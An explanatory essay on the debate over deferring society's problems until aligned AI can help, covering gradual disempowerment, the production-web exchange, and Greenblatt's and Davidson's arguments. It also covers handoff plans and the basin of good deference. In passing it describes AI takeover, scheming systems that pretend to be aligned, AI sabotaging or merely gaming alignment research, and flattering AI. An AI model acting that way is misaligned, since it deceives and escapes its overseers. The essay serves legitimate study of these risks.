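# Solving AI alignment first and leaving society's other problems to aligned AI

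## What it means to leave social problems to later AI

AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of them think the first priority is to make sure that powerful AI systems do not seize control from the people who build and use them. Advanced AI would also bring other problems, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few hands, and the treatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration. These researchers think most of those problems can wait until more capable and trustworthy AI systems can help with them. Several authors call this "punting". Opponents reply that by then it will be too late to solve some of the problems, or that trustworthy AI would not solve them at all.

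### Alignment, takeover and superintelligence

Much of the dispute depends on a narrow meaning of the word *alignment*. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its user wants. It only has to try, so an aligned system can still make mistakes, including moral ones. In Christiano's essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its owner wants them counts as aligned, even if the owner wanted something else. Christiano prefers this definition partly because broader ones include problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need different techniques. The usual definition of alignment therefore already reflects a judgment about which problems are more urgent.

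Whose wishes the system follows is a separate matter. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early research agenda on extinction risk from AI, sorts cases by the number of human parties and AI systems involved. The simplest case has one of each, and the human party may be a person or an institution organised well enough to act as one. Alignment in this case is called *single-single alignment*. The definition doesn't mention humanity as a whole, so a bank's AI system meets it by faithfully pursuing the bank's aims, regardless of how that affects the bank's customers.

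Alignment research aims above all to prevent an *AI takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems seize control from humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader term, "loss of control", for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if there is enough disruption. A small group of people could also use AI to seize power, and single-single alignment doesn't protect against this because the group would want AI systems that obey it.

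*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. It might arrive through an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) roughly estimate that research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The growth rate of human and AI labour combined is an average of the two rates, weighted by size, so it stays low while AI does little of the work and jumps once AI labour rivals human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

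One thought experiment conveys the pace by compressing the years 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The United States then drops the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human brains, terms of office and treaty negotiations would not speed up to match, which explains most of the worry about timing.

### Problems that obedient AI can leave in place

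A *structural problem* lies in how a society distributes power, wealth or decisions. It can persist even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

Who receives the income from AI is one such problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century. Most people can buy things because they are paid for their work. If AI systems do that work instead, the income no longer goes mainly to workers. By default it goes to whoever owns the systems, even if the systems behave as intended.

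Another problem is who controls a government that no longer needs workers or soldiers. Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and those people could refuse. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies and its force from machines depends on far fewer people. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that some group could use AI of only intermediate ability to entrench itself in a country or an AI company. The group would then also control the better AI that came later.

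Another such problem is the legal status of *digital minds*, AI systems whose interests may matter morally. Aligning a digital mind with its owner does not settle what the owner should be allowed to do to it, and by default it will have no legal rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse say almost nobody has tried to work out what protections would look like. They see a case for letting digital minds own property, make contracts and sue for harm, but warn that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital minds legitimate power.

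These three are not the only such problems. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* uses the term "post-alignment problems" for everything that could still go catastrophically wrong after researchers solve alignment. These problems, only some of which are structural, include the misuse of AI by bad actors, the neglect of animals, and moral error, in which people direct powerful AI towards the wrong ends.

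### Three versions of the strategy

The disputed strategy is to prevent AI takeover, obtain AI systems that people can trust, and let those systems help with society's other problems.

*ARCHES*, a research agenda from 2020, describes a similar optimistic view, in which people who can each direct a powerful AI system would manage to coordinate by ordinary political means, so nobody needs to develop technical solutions for many people and many systems in advance. The agenda supports this view with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A counterexample is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in the US stock market. This view leaves the problem to future people more than to future AI, but its practical advice is much the same. *ARCHES*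 does not predict whether the optimists will prove right, and recommends preparing anyway.

People can mean different things by deferring problems. The boldest version is to do no early work on anything except alignment. The argument for it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse present in order to criticize, is that misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while aligned superintelligence could solve them. This version fails if even one other serious problem does its damage before aligned superintelligence can solve it.

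A milder version is to do less work now, on the grounds that later AI labour will far exceed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for drug discovery. If AI will soon greatly speed up the search for new drugs, extra money for searching by hand today helps only until that AI arrives. This version is a claim about the value of extra effort now, so it allows exceptions. It also leaves open how much less to do, which a funder would want to know.

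The most selective version is to work now only on what cannot wait, which is roughly the position MacAskill and Moorhouse take. They would put off most preparation for nanotechnology, apart from keeping a few experts on it. They would start now on problems that arise before AI can help, and on problems whose *window of opportunity*, the period in which a given solution is still available, closes early. They would also work on getting useful AI to decision-makers sooner. How much is deferred depends on how many problems cannot wait. Their list includes destructive weapons, concentration of power, damage to public reasoning, digital minds and the governance of space, so they would defer fairly little. Someone who held the same principle but thought only one or two problems qualified could spend the money very differently.

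It is also unclear which AI is supposed to help. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, a companion to the essay on pausing, considers building AI of about human ability, setting it to work on these problems, and holding off on superintelligence until the work is done. This plan also leaves the problems to later AI, but to a less capable AI with more time. The essay argues that the plan probably wouldn't work, because AI is likely to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, and so to set off an intelligence explosion too early.

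### The claim that started the argument

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues published the thesis of *gradual disempowerment*, which opened a dispute over a strategy that had commonly been assumed. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. Both safeguards weaken as AI replaces people in more roles. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions lose ground to those that do not. People's loss of influence spreads because companies can use their profits from replacing people to influence law and public opinion, which brings them more profit. This could happen without any AI system plotting it and without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an effectively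 irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction. They conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

If that is right, the strategy can solve alignment and still fail. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes this as a game with two phases. In Phase 1, people must solve alignment and survive catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they must keep effective control of a world in which AI outcompetes them at nearly everything. The thesis is an argument about incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues support it more with mechanisms than with measurements. The 60% labour share measures what the present economy pays for human work, so it cannot show what institutions would do once they stopped needing that work. Defenders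 of the strategy think people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and act on it.

### A test case: a citizens' share of AI income

The *handoff* is the point or period at which AI systems take over work and decisions that humans can no longer check or keep up with. Suppose a country is considering a law that guarantees every citizen a fixed share of the income from AI. Must it pass the law before the handoff, or can it wait until afterwards?

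Politicians have begun to propose laws roughly like this. In June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would at first pay everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. In August a congressional report warned of constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

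Roll Call reports that President Trump has also spoken of giving "pieces" of AI companies to the American public, and that OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's policy ideas as early and exploratory. Sanders's public fund would hold voting shares, which a board of seven could use to block decisions that harm the public. A dividend alone would not give people that power, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably on redistributed wealth but lose their say over what the economy is for.

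There are reasonable arguments for either date. Before the handoff, companies still need workers and governments still need taxpaying voters, so citizens have bargaining power. After it, a government would know how large the income is and who receives it, and AI advisers might draft a much better law. An early law might also be badly designed, or a later government might repeal it.

### Four positions and three questions

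People who want to solve alignment first would leave most of the work on such a law until trustworthy AI can help with it. Those who think some problems cannot wait would ask whether the chance to pass the law will disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect it might, because they think agreements to share power after very capable AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A third camp, which includes Kulveit and colleagues, holds that aligned AI would not by itself fix a problem of this kind, because institutions that no longer depend on citizens have little reason to look after them. Others would delay the handoff itself. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues for a global moratorium on superintelligence to buy time for both alignment and the other problems. The camps overlap a good deal, since someone can want a pause and also want the law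 passed this year.

Three questions divide them, and the citizens' share gives each a concrete form.

How much is lost by waiting depends on whether early outcomes become permanent. If a country enters the handoff without the law but can still adopt it ten years later, the loss is ten years of payments. If the owners of AI can block the law from then on, the country has reached *lock-in*, a state of affairs that is extremely hard to reverse for a very long time. In the middle case, *path dependence*, the early choice influences later outcomes without fully determining them.

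It matters whether people keep their *bargaining power*, the ability to obtain concessions because others need their labour, money, votes or consent. A right to a share of AI income is worth more to citizens who can exert pressure if the payments stop.

Leaving social problems to later AI depends on whether good AI advice arrives in time and whether those in power follow it. An honest and very capable AI adviser might recommend a law to a government that doesn't want to pass it.

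## The case for solving alignment first

For more than twenty years, people have argued for putting alignment ahead of other problems. At first they wanted to postpone philosophical problems, such as what a superintelligence ought to aim at. Since about 2021 the argument has mostly been about problems involving companies and governments, which are riskier to postpone.

### Early versions

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the builders of a safe superintelligence would have to keep its goals stable while it rewrites itself, choose something good for it to do, and specify its goals in a way that doesn't accidentally wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky thought the last task was the hardest. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Most people preferred to argue about what the AI should be for, which is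 easier and more fun. Yudkowsky compared this to planning the victory party before there was any prospect of putting up a fight. Without a technical solution, the designers' good intentions would not affect the outcome.

Yudkowsky also proposed leaving most of the moral question to the AI. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. His example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A doesn't help him. The AI would extend this reasoning to moral questions that Fred doesn't yet know how to ask. It would need less agreement to rule something out than to bring it about, and if people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it would stop or call a programmer.

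Yudkowsky thought the choice of aim mattered, because a project can fail on the last step as easily as on the first. He believed that most successful revolutions go on to wreak havoc.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar case about philosophy in general, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". A superintelligence, or even a moderately enhanced human mind, would do better than today's thinkers on fundamental questions, so it may make sense to postpone those questions until such minds exist. This is easiest to accept for subjects like metaphysics, where questions can usually wait. Decisions about laws and political rights may be harder to postpone.

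The AI Yudkowsky proposed would answer to humanity as a whole, so it would automatically consider people without power. Most people who now want to solve alignment first mean single-single alignment, in which one AI system answers to one person or group. Whoever controls the system would then have to decide to help people without power.

### The argument in two branches

The modern argument is the one that MacAskill and Moorhouse criticise, that alignment should come first whether AI turns out to be misaligned or aligned. With its assumptions written out, it goes like this:

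1. People don't have enough time before superintelligence arrives to work properly on everything.
2. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and earlier work on society's other problems will have been wasted.
3. If superintelligence is aligned, it will be able to solve those problems much better than people can today.
4. The problems will still be solvable when it arrives.
5. The people who direct it will use it to solve them.
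6. So, until researchers solve alignment, work on alignment should come before nearly everything else.

People who would delay the handoff reject premise 1, because a moratorium would make time for both kinds of work. People who think aligned AI would not fix social problems reject premise 3. Plans for a handoff to AI, such as Redwood Research's plan for deferring to AI, are meant to make premise 3 true. People who say that some problems cannot wait reject premise 4, and how often they are right depends on whether early arrangements become permanent. Premise 5 is doubtful if ordinary people lose their bargaining power, if good AI advice comes too late, or if leaders ignore it.

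There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3. An AI system might be aligned enough not to seize power but still not quite do what people want. Much of the debate since 2021 has been about whether such systems would be common and whether they would be dangerous.

### The 2021 exchange about the "production web"

In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who co-wrote the *ARCHES* agenda, published several stories under the title *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In the main one, companies automate their management, and the most automated companies negotiate and build faster than the rest. They trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only placating them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the factories too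 heavily, and the companies defend them too well, for anyone to shut them down. Production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive. Which company, bank or government takes which step makes little difference to the ending, because competition pushes all of them the same way.

Several alignment researchers replied that the story only works if the AI is misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the automated managers in it don't pursue their owners' goals. Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine in the company shared it. A company run by aligned AI would also automate fully, trade quickly and invest as much as it could, but it could hand over the proceeds when its owners asked for them. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity. An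 aligned AI chief executive would also tell the board what it expected to happen.

Critch answered with a more detailed account of how a board loses control even though its AI chief executive follows instructions throughout. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down while its rivals speed up, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it first. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach a deal.

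Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A number slightly below 1 can behave very differently from 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Another commenter imagined two AI systems that each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. If each responds optimally to the other, they might compete for resources until the Earth is uninhabitable, although both are mostly aligned. The same commenter thought that training systems to do what people would approve of might avoid this, since nobody would approve of that outcome.

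Christiano replied that the AI in Critch's account is clearly misaligned. Alignment research is supposed to prevent exactly the kind of system that keeps its owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really want.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what to call the problem. Christiano had earlier described a slow catastrophe of this kind in *What failure looks like*, in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, and presented it as a result of failing to solve alignment. After Critch's stories appeared, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* to imagine what happens if alignment turns out to be hard, and described it as similar to Critch's stories in many ways. If an AI system counts as misaligned whenever it knowingly lets its owners drift into disaster, premise 3 is easier to believe.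 But solving alignment is then a bigger job, because a system that merely follows instructions won't count as aligned.

Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much a company gives up by continuing to care about people. Christiano thinks it gives up very little. He estimates that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which helps Christiano's case.) Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such an economy. Critch agrees that the company gives up very little in the long run, but thinks ruthless companies could pull ahead early on because everyone else would fail to agree on how to restrain them.

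The AI researcher Carl Shulman thought a few governments would be able to restrain those developing AI. By his figures, the United States had an economy of more than $20 trillion, or more than $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, and China's was more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, the leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. Shulman thought this would be more like avoiding nuclear war than agreeing on climate policy.

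Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other to human extinction this century by giving up control of their technology. Critch put the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at about 3% at most. Shulman accepted that a disaster might involve many companies and countries, but thought that reasonably good single-single alignment would remove most of the risk.

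Kosoy and Shulman also argued that aligned AI could do much of the research Critch wanted. If AI systems need better ways to cooperate, people with aligned AI can ask it to find some. Kosoy thought this was plausible and wanted more research on it. Critch preferred to build systems that fit safely into society from the start, rather than hope they would later work out that their users wanted them to fit in safely.

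### Greenblatt's argument from AI advisers

*Gradual Disempowerment* revived the dispute in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a series of comments that the process the paper describes wouldn't disempower all humans if researchers had solved single-single alignment with a low *alignment tax*. He assumes that developers would give up little to make a system aligned, so nobody would gain much by using a misaligned one instead.

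Greenblatt first argues that people will train AI systems to advise them and will ask what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government. If the answer is that all humans would lose power, people will do something else. This could fail if people never asked, didn't take the answer seriously, or had no AI system that tried to give good advice. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that any of these would happen in a world that had really solved single-single alignment.

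Leaders also have selfish reasons to ask. Chief executives who want to stay in charge are unlikely to hand their companies to AI systems that serve the company's mission and no longer answer to them. Greenblatt agrees that it would be dangerous to align every AI system as closely as possible to something like a non-profit's mission. But most people who hold power would be too shrewd to give it away like this. They would also want the AI systems that run their organisations to be honest, at least with them. Shareholders who learned that a new structure would leave them dead or powerless would vote against it.

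People could each have an AI representative that looks after their interests. A shareholder can't follow everything a fully automated company does, but a representative could, and could raise the alarm. Greenblatt proposes this as a solution, and says that people who don't expect good representation to be available have a real disagreement with him.

Some organisations might still go wrong. Greenblatt expects AI advisers to make this obvious to everyone else, who could then use the courts or other means to stop them. Even if a few of these organisations took the resources they controlled for themselves, they would probably have only part of the world's resources.

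Rivals don't have to cooperate for this to work. Greenblatt expects ordinary self-interest to keep at least some humans in power, even if they waste resources fighting one another. He concedes that, in principle, everyone could look after their own power and still lose it because of the harm they do to each other, but he has not seen a plausible account of how this would happen. Kulveit and David Krueger, another author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, think Greenblatt overestimates how much control leaders have and how much time competition would leave them to take advice.

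Even if Greenblatt is right, the argument shows only that *some* humans would keep power. A president would act if an honest AI adviser warned that a new arrangement threatened the presidency, but might be happy with one that threatened only ordinary citizens. So the argument gives little reason to expect a law that guarantees every citizen a share of AI income. Citizens would need their own representatives and a way to make the government listen to them.

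### Davidson's reasons for waiting

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, compares gradual disempowerment with two more sudden dangers, an AI takeover and a coup by people using AI. Davidson considers work on both sudden dangers urgent because by the time either became obvious, it might be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people would be pushing hard to make it succeed. The piece is a set of rough notes that Davidson shared after a couple of days of reading and thinking about the paper on gradual disempowerment.

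Gradual disempowerment would give more warning. Once it had begun, people would understand it much better and could respond much more effectively than they can now. They could also use powerful AI to help, as long as it wasn't sabotaging them. Elsewhere in the notes, Davidson imagines millions of superintelligent AI systems working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. A million such systems would do at least as much thinking as 100 million people. If society could put even a small part of that labour into its economic and political problems, the work done on them would far exceed what researchers can do today.

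Davidson also thinks that everyone would want to respond if humans were losing power. In the most extreme version, all humans lose power completely, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how a few dozen such people could let this happen if truthful AI systems were warning them. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and AI could help them reach agreements. Governments can regulate companies, and only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Davidson adds that people with capital would keep earning income from it.

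This argument is strongest for harms that threaten the people in charge. They would have much less reason to stop a loss of influence that affects only other people, even if it were just as gradual and visible.

Davidson doesn't think handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle difficult problems better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Davidson disagrees on this point with much of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which treats the loss of human decision-making as something to prevent.

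### Whether partly aligned AI would last

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a threat when AI is only partly aligned. Such systems don't plot to take over, but they don't fully serve people either, and competition pushes people to rely on them anyway. The two-branch argument leaves out this case, though Davidson suggests the problem may resolve without intervention.

Partial alignment wouldn't last, because gradual disempowerment would take years, and people would use AI systems to work on alignment during that time. If the systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, their successors would be better aligned and make more progress, and so on. If they made little progress, one explanation would be that they were secretly sabotaging the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

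Another explanation is that the systems earn good marks for their alignment research without really trying to solve the problem. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this and try to fix it, because such systems would have no reason to hide what they were doing. They might succeed, or they might produce AI that does seek power. Davidson allows that partial misalignment could still persist. Alignment might get harder as AI systems become more capable and do more complicated work, so that even millions of AI researchers couldn't keep up.

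I would not lean heavily on this part of the case.

### Davidson's tenfold estimate

Davidson believes there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, but guesses they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The guess comes from rough notes and has no model or data behind it. It is unclear whether Davidson is comparing these scenarios with each of the other two dangers or with both together.

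The estimate is relative, so its importance depends on how likely the other dangers are. Someone who put them at 20% would put total disempowerment at 2%, which is low but not negligible when the loss could be permanent. The estimate also gives only limited support to the two-branch argument, because the notes support deferring work on gradual disempowerment in particular. Concentration of power can also remain a problem after researchers solve alignment, and Davidson does not want to leave AI-enabled coups until later.

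### What they concede

Greenblatt and Davidson both take human power grabs seriously. Greenblatt thinks it plausible, or even likely, that some people would align AI systems to themselves, deceive everyone else about it, and gradually gain more power. They might do this partly by denying others access to AI advisers or tampering with the advice. Greenblatt thinks there are several reasonable ways to prevent this, but they differ from the remedies *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes.

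Greenblatt also lists other problems that alignment might not solve. Power might be badly distributed from the start, AI might make people worse at working out what is true, and people might waste the vast resources of space. Greenblatt finds it fairly plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during a period of very fast AI progress, even without any misalignment. If all this could still happen, ruling out total human disempowerment is a very narrow achievement.

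Shulman's reassurance also has limits. The United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned AI advisers, though Shulman thinks they probably wouldn't. Small companies or countries might also catch up with the great powers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before anyone could stop them, in which case a deal among a few leaders would not be enough.

Davidson shares the worry about states that no longer need their citizens' labour. Power could then become concentrated without anyone setting out to seize it, as elites let competition continue and everyone else loses influence. Davidson considers this a real risk, but less worrying than AI-enabled coups because coups would concentrate power more.

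Davidson also tries to construct the strongest case that total disempowerment could happen after researchers have solved alignment. In this scenario, companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and truthful AI makes the companies look bad. They don't admit this even to themselves, so their owners and employees have no truthful AI either. Governments want AI that justifies what they are already doing. A few people still seek out honest advice, but they control less than 1% of the world's wealth, and everyone else takes their warnings as attacks.

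Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and this honesty may carry over to questions they can't check. Employees will have strong reasons to want the truth, and a company could use truthful models internally even if it sold flattering ones to the public.

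## How a handoff to AI is supposed to work

Leaving society's problems to aligned AI means relying on work that people can't do in time and often can't check. Checking a new theory of alignment, or a strategy for dealing with a foreign government, can take nearly as long as developing it. People who checked everything would lose most of the speed that made AI attractive. At some point they have to stop checking, and anyone who plans to defer problems to AI has to explain when that point comes.

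### Trust and decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguish two kinds of handoff. In a *trust handoff*, people give AI systems enough power that the systems could take control if they chose to. In a *decision handoff*, AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves them.

People already hand over both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program hands over trust, because the AI could hide security holes that the programmer would never notice. The programmer also hands over decisions by accepting any design the AI suggests unless it looks obviously wrong at a glance. Experts can hand over decisions while believing that they are still in charge. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional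 analysts worked with an AI agent that researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The agent therefore largely determined their choices, but its advice wasn't necessarily bad, because such choices often have more than one reasonable answer.

The large examples come from *AI 2027*, the group's earlier fictional account of a race to superintelligence. In September 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 run in a company's data centres and help with their network security. The company has also asked them to design and align their own successor. This is a trust handoff, because if Agent-4 is only pretending to be loyal, its descendants could plausibly end up controlling the world. By July 2028 a different system, Safer-4, obeys a human committee but negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart on its own. The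 committee raises no objection. Whenever its members objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. The committee has handed over the decision, although it could still say no.

An AI system can be trustworthy and still be a bad choice to make decisions. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare such a system to a candidate for chief executive of a charity. The candidate might never lie to the board and might leave quietly if dismissed, but have such different priorities, or be so willing to take risks, that the charity ends up in a position the board never wanted.

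People might entrust power to AI anyway because the alternatives look worse. For example, two countries in an arms race may not trust each other's promises, but they might trust AI systems that both had designed to enforce a treaty. More often, people may want AI to make decisions and find no way to let it do so without also giving it the power to take over.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the people in charge to trust AI systems too early, while the risk still outweighs the benefit, and to hand over decisions too late, long after human involvement has begun mostly to slow things down. In between, AI systems could seize the world, but nobody would let them fix problems that they could fix much faster than people. Society would then be running the risk of a handoff without getting much of the help that anyone deferring social problems is counting on. Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't confident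 in this prediction, and they allow that such a period might make sense if the systems were obedient but had the wrong priorities.

One critic thinks the distinction is too vague to test. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders if they acted together, but few people would say that shareholders have handed over trust to the working class. If a trust handoff has happened whenever AI systems could win by all coordinating, then almost any economy that relied on AI would qualify. People could then easily confuse that weak claim with the much stronger one that a really dangerous handoff is inevitable. The critic would rather ask how much oversight AI systems receive, and whether power lies with one system or with many that compete. Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that the concepts should be easier to measure, but they don't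 agree that the concepts are untestable.

The critic is probably right that nobody will be able to put a date on a trust handoff. Distinguishing it from a decision handoff still helps when reading plans, because people who promise to keep a "human in the loop" are usually talking about decisions. Even *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, defines handoff as humans handing over significant decision-making power and leaves out trust.

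A company could also hand over trust without explicitly deciding to. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI systems to do most of the work of developing better AI within a short period. People would eventually be reading the results of experiments that AI systems had run and reviewing reports that the systems had written.

### What the AI systems would have to do

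Greenblatt would rather make the handoff deliberately, and he sets out a plan in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026. By deferring, he means that AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage risks from outside the company, and make the strategic decisions. In the terms above, this is close to a complete decision handoff, at least over safety at an AI company, and it also involves a trust handoff.

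He writes mainly for a company in a hurry. If nobody can get more time, he thinks a rushed handoff is probably the best strategy available, though he thinks it would pose huge risks and would much prefer to have the time.

Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes as much thought as human researchers would put in over 25 years, and that a company's reckless rival is three months behind. To finish before the rival catches up, the company's AI systems would have to work 100 times as fast as people. If people checked everything, the AI systems might manage only ten times human speed. That would be enough if the job needed only two and a half years of human thought. Whether the company could keep checking everything therefore depends heavily on the size of the job, which nobody knows.

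The systems would have to keep each new generation of AI aligned and improve whatever abilities lagged behind, such as judgment on philosophical questions. At the same time, they would have to deal with outside dangers, including misaligned AI at other companies, terrorists, foreign adversaries, and a collapse in people's ability to work out what is true. They would also have to decide when to make AI more capable. Sometimes the safest choice might be to build a system whose alignment they weren't sure of, because waiting would let a rival build something worse. People would have no good way to check such a decision beforehand.

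Greenblatt's target is AI that does about as well as a diverse group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers would. Thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies would each think at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, so each might do a decade or two of work with little human involvement. Even if every copy started out sensible, over that time they might talk one another into something crazy or form an echo chamber closed to outside arguments.

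One objection to a handoff is that AI safety researchers disagree enormously about what to do, which suggests that good judgment on these questions is hard to come by. Greenblatt mostly rejects this objection. He names four well-known researchers, including Kokotajlo, who disagree with one another a great deal, and thinks AI with judgment comparable to any of theirs would probably be good enough. Poor judgment within that range might make the project five times slower, but it wouldn't usually be fatal. He adds that human researchers doing the same work would have the same disagreements. This is a good answer to people who would give the work to human researchers instead, but a much weaker one to people who think nobody should be doing it at this speed. Greenblatt accepts that the objection might still show that the overall risk is high.

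His plan also makes a large assumption by mostly setting aside the possibility that the AI systems are *scheming*, meaning that they pretend to be aligned while pursuing aims of their own. He doesn't consider scheming unlikely, and he thinks avoiding it is a large fraction of the difficulty, but he deals with it elsewhere.

### Why he would hand over to weaker systems

Greenblatt recommends that a company hand over to AI systems only slightly above the minimum ability the work requires, rather than wait for the most capable AI it could build.

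Greenblatt's main reason is that more capable systems are more likely to scheme unnoticed. People can also supervise a weaker system better on any given task, which makes it easier to train it to do what they want. If someone steals a weaker system, or uses it to grab power, the damage is smaller, although he thinks any AI good enough for a handoff would already be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

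A weaker system would also be slower, but he doesn't think this matters much. AI no cleverer than the best human experts might still run more than 30 times as fast as they do. In his example, a job that would take people two years would take about five weeks for a system 20 times as fast as people, and a day and a half for one 500 times as fast. People would already have spent several months preparing the first handoff, so the extra speed would save little time by comparison.

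The comparison changes for a bigger job. Twenty-five years of human work would take the slower system 15 months, which is too long for a company with a rival close behind. Greenblatt answers that the first systems don't have to do everything themselves, because they can build faster successors once they have worked out how to do so safely, and they will have had much more time to think about it than people would.

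He also worries about companies that don't plan to hand over early. Putting AI in charge sounds frightening, so a company may put it off while continuing to make AI more powerful, which feels like ordinary business. It would then end up with systems that are harder to align and no better prepared for a handoff. He would accept slowing down to prepare.

The biggest threat to this part of the plan is that it may be impossible to build an AI that is only just good enough. Some of the work involves subjects with very little data, so an AI might need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. An AI that learned that efficiently could soon become far better than any human at most things, because it can train on far more material than a person could read in a lifetime. Greenblatt guesses that handoff doesn't require this kind of learning, but he isn't confident, and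 says he has no particular solution if it does.

### The basin of good deference

The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because they could improve the next ones. Greenblatt calls the condition for this a *basin of good deference*. AI systems are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent without causing a catastrophe. They are like a ball that rolls towards the bottom of a bowl if it starts anywhere inside the rim, but rolls away if it starts outside.

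The idea extends an older one about *corrigibility*, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down. A sufficiently corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, since that is what they want. Greenblatt's version requires more than corrigibility, because an AI willing to accept correction could still make a disastrous strategic mistake, particularly when the people who might correct it no longer understand what it is doing.

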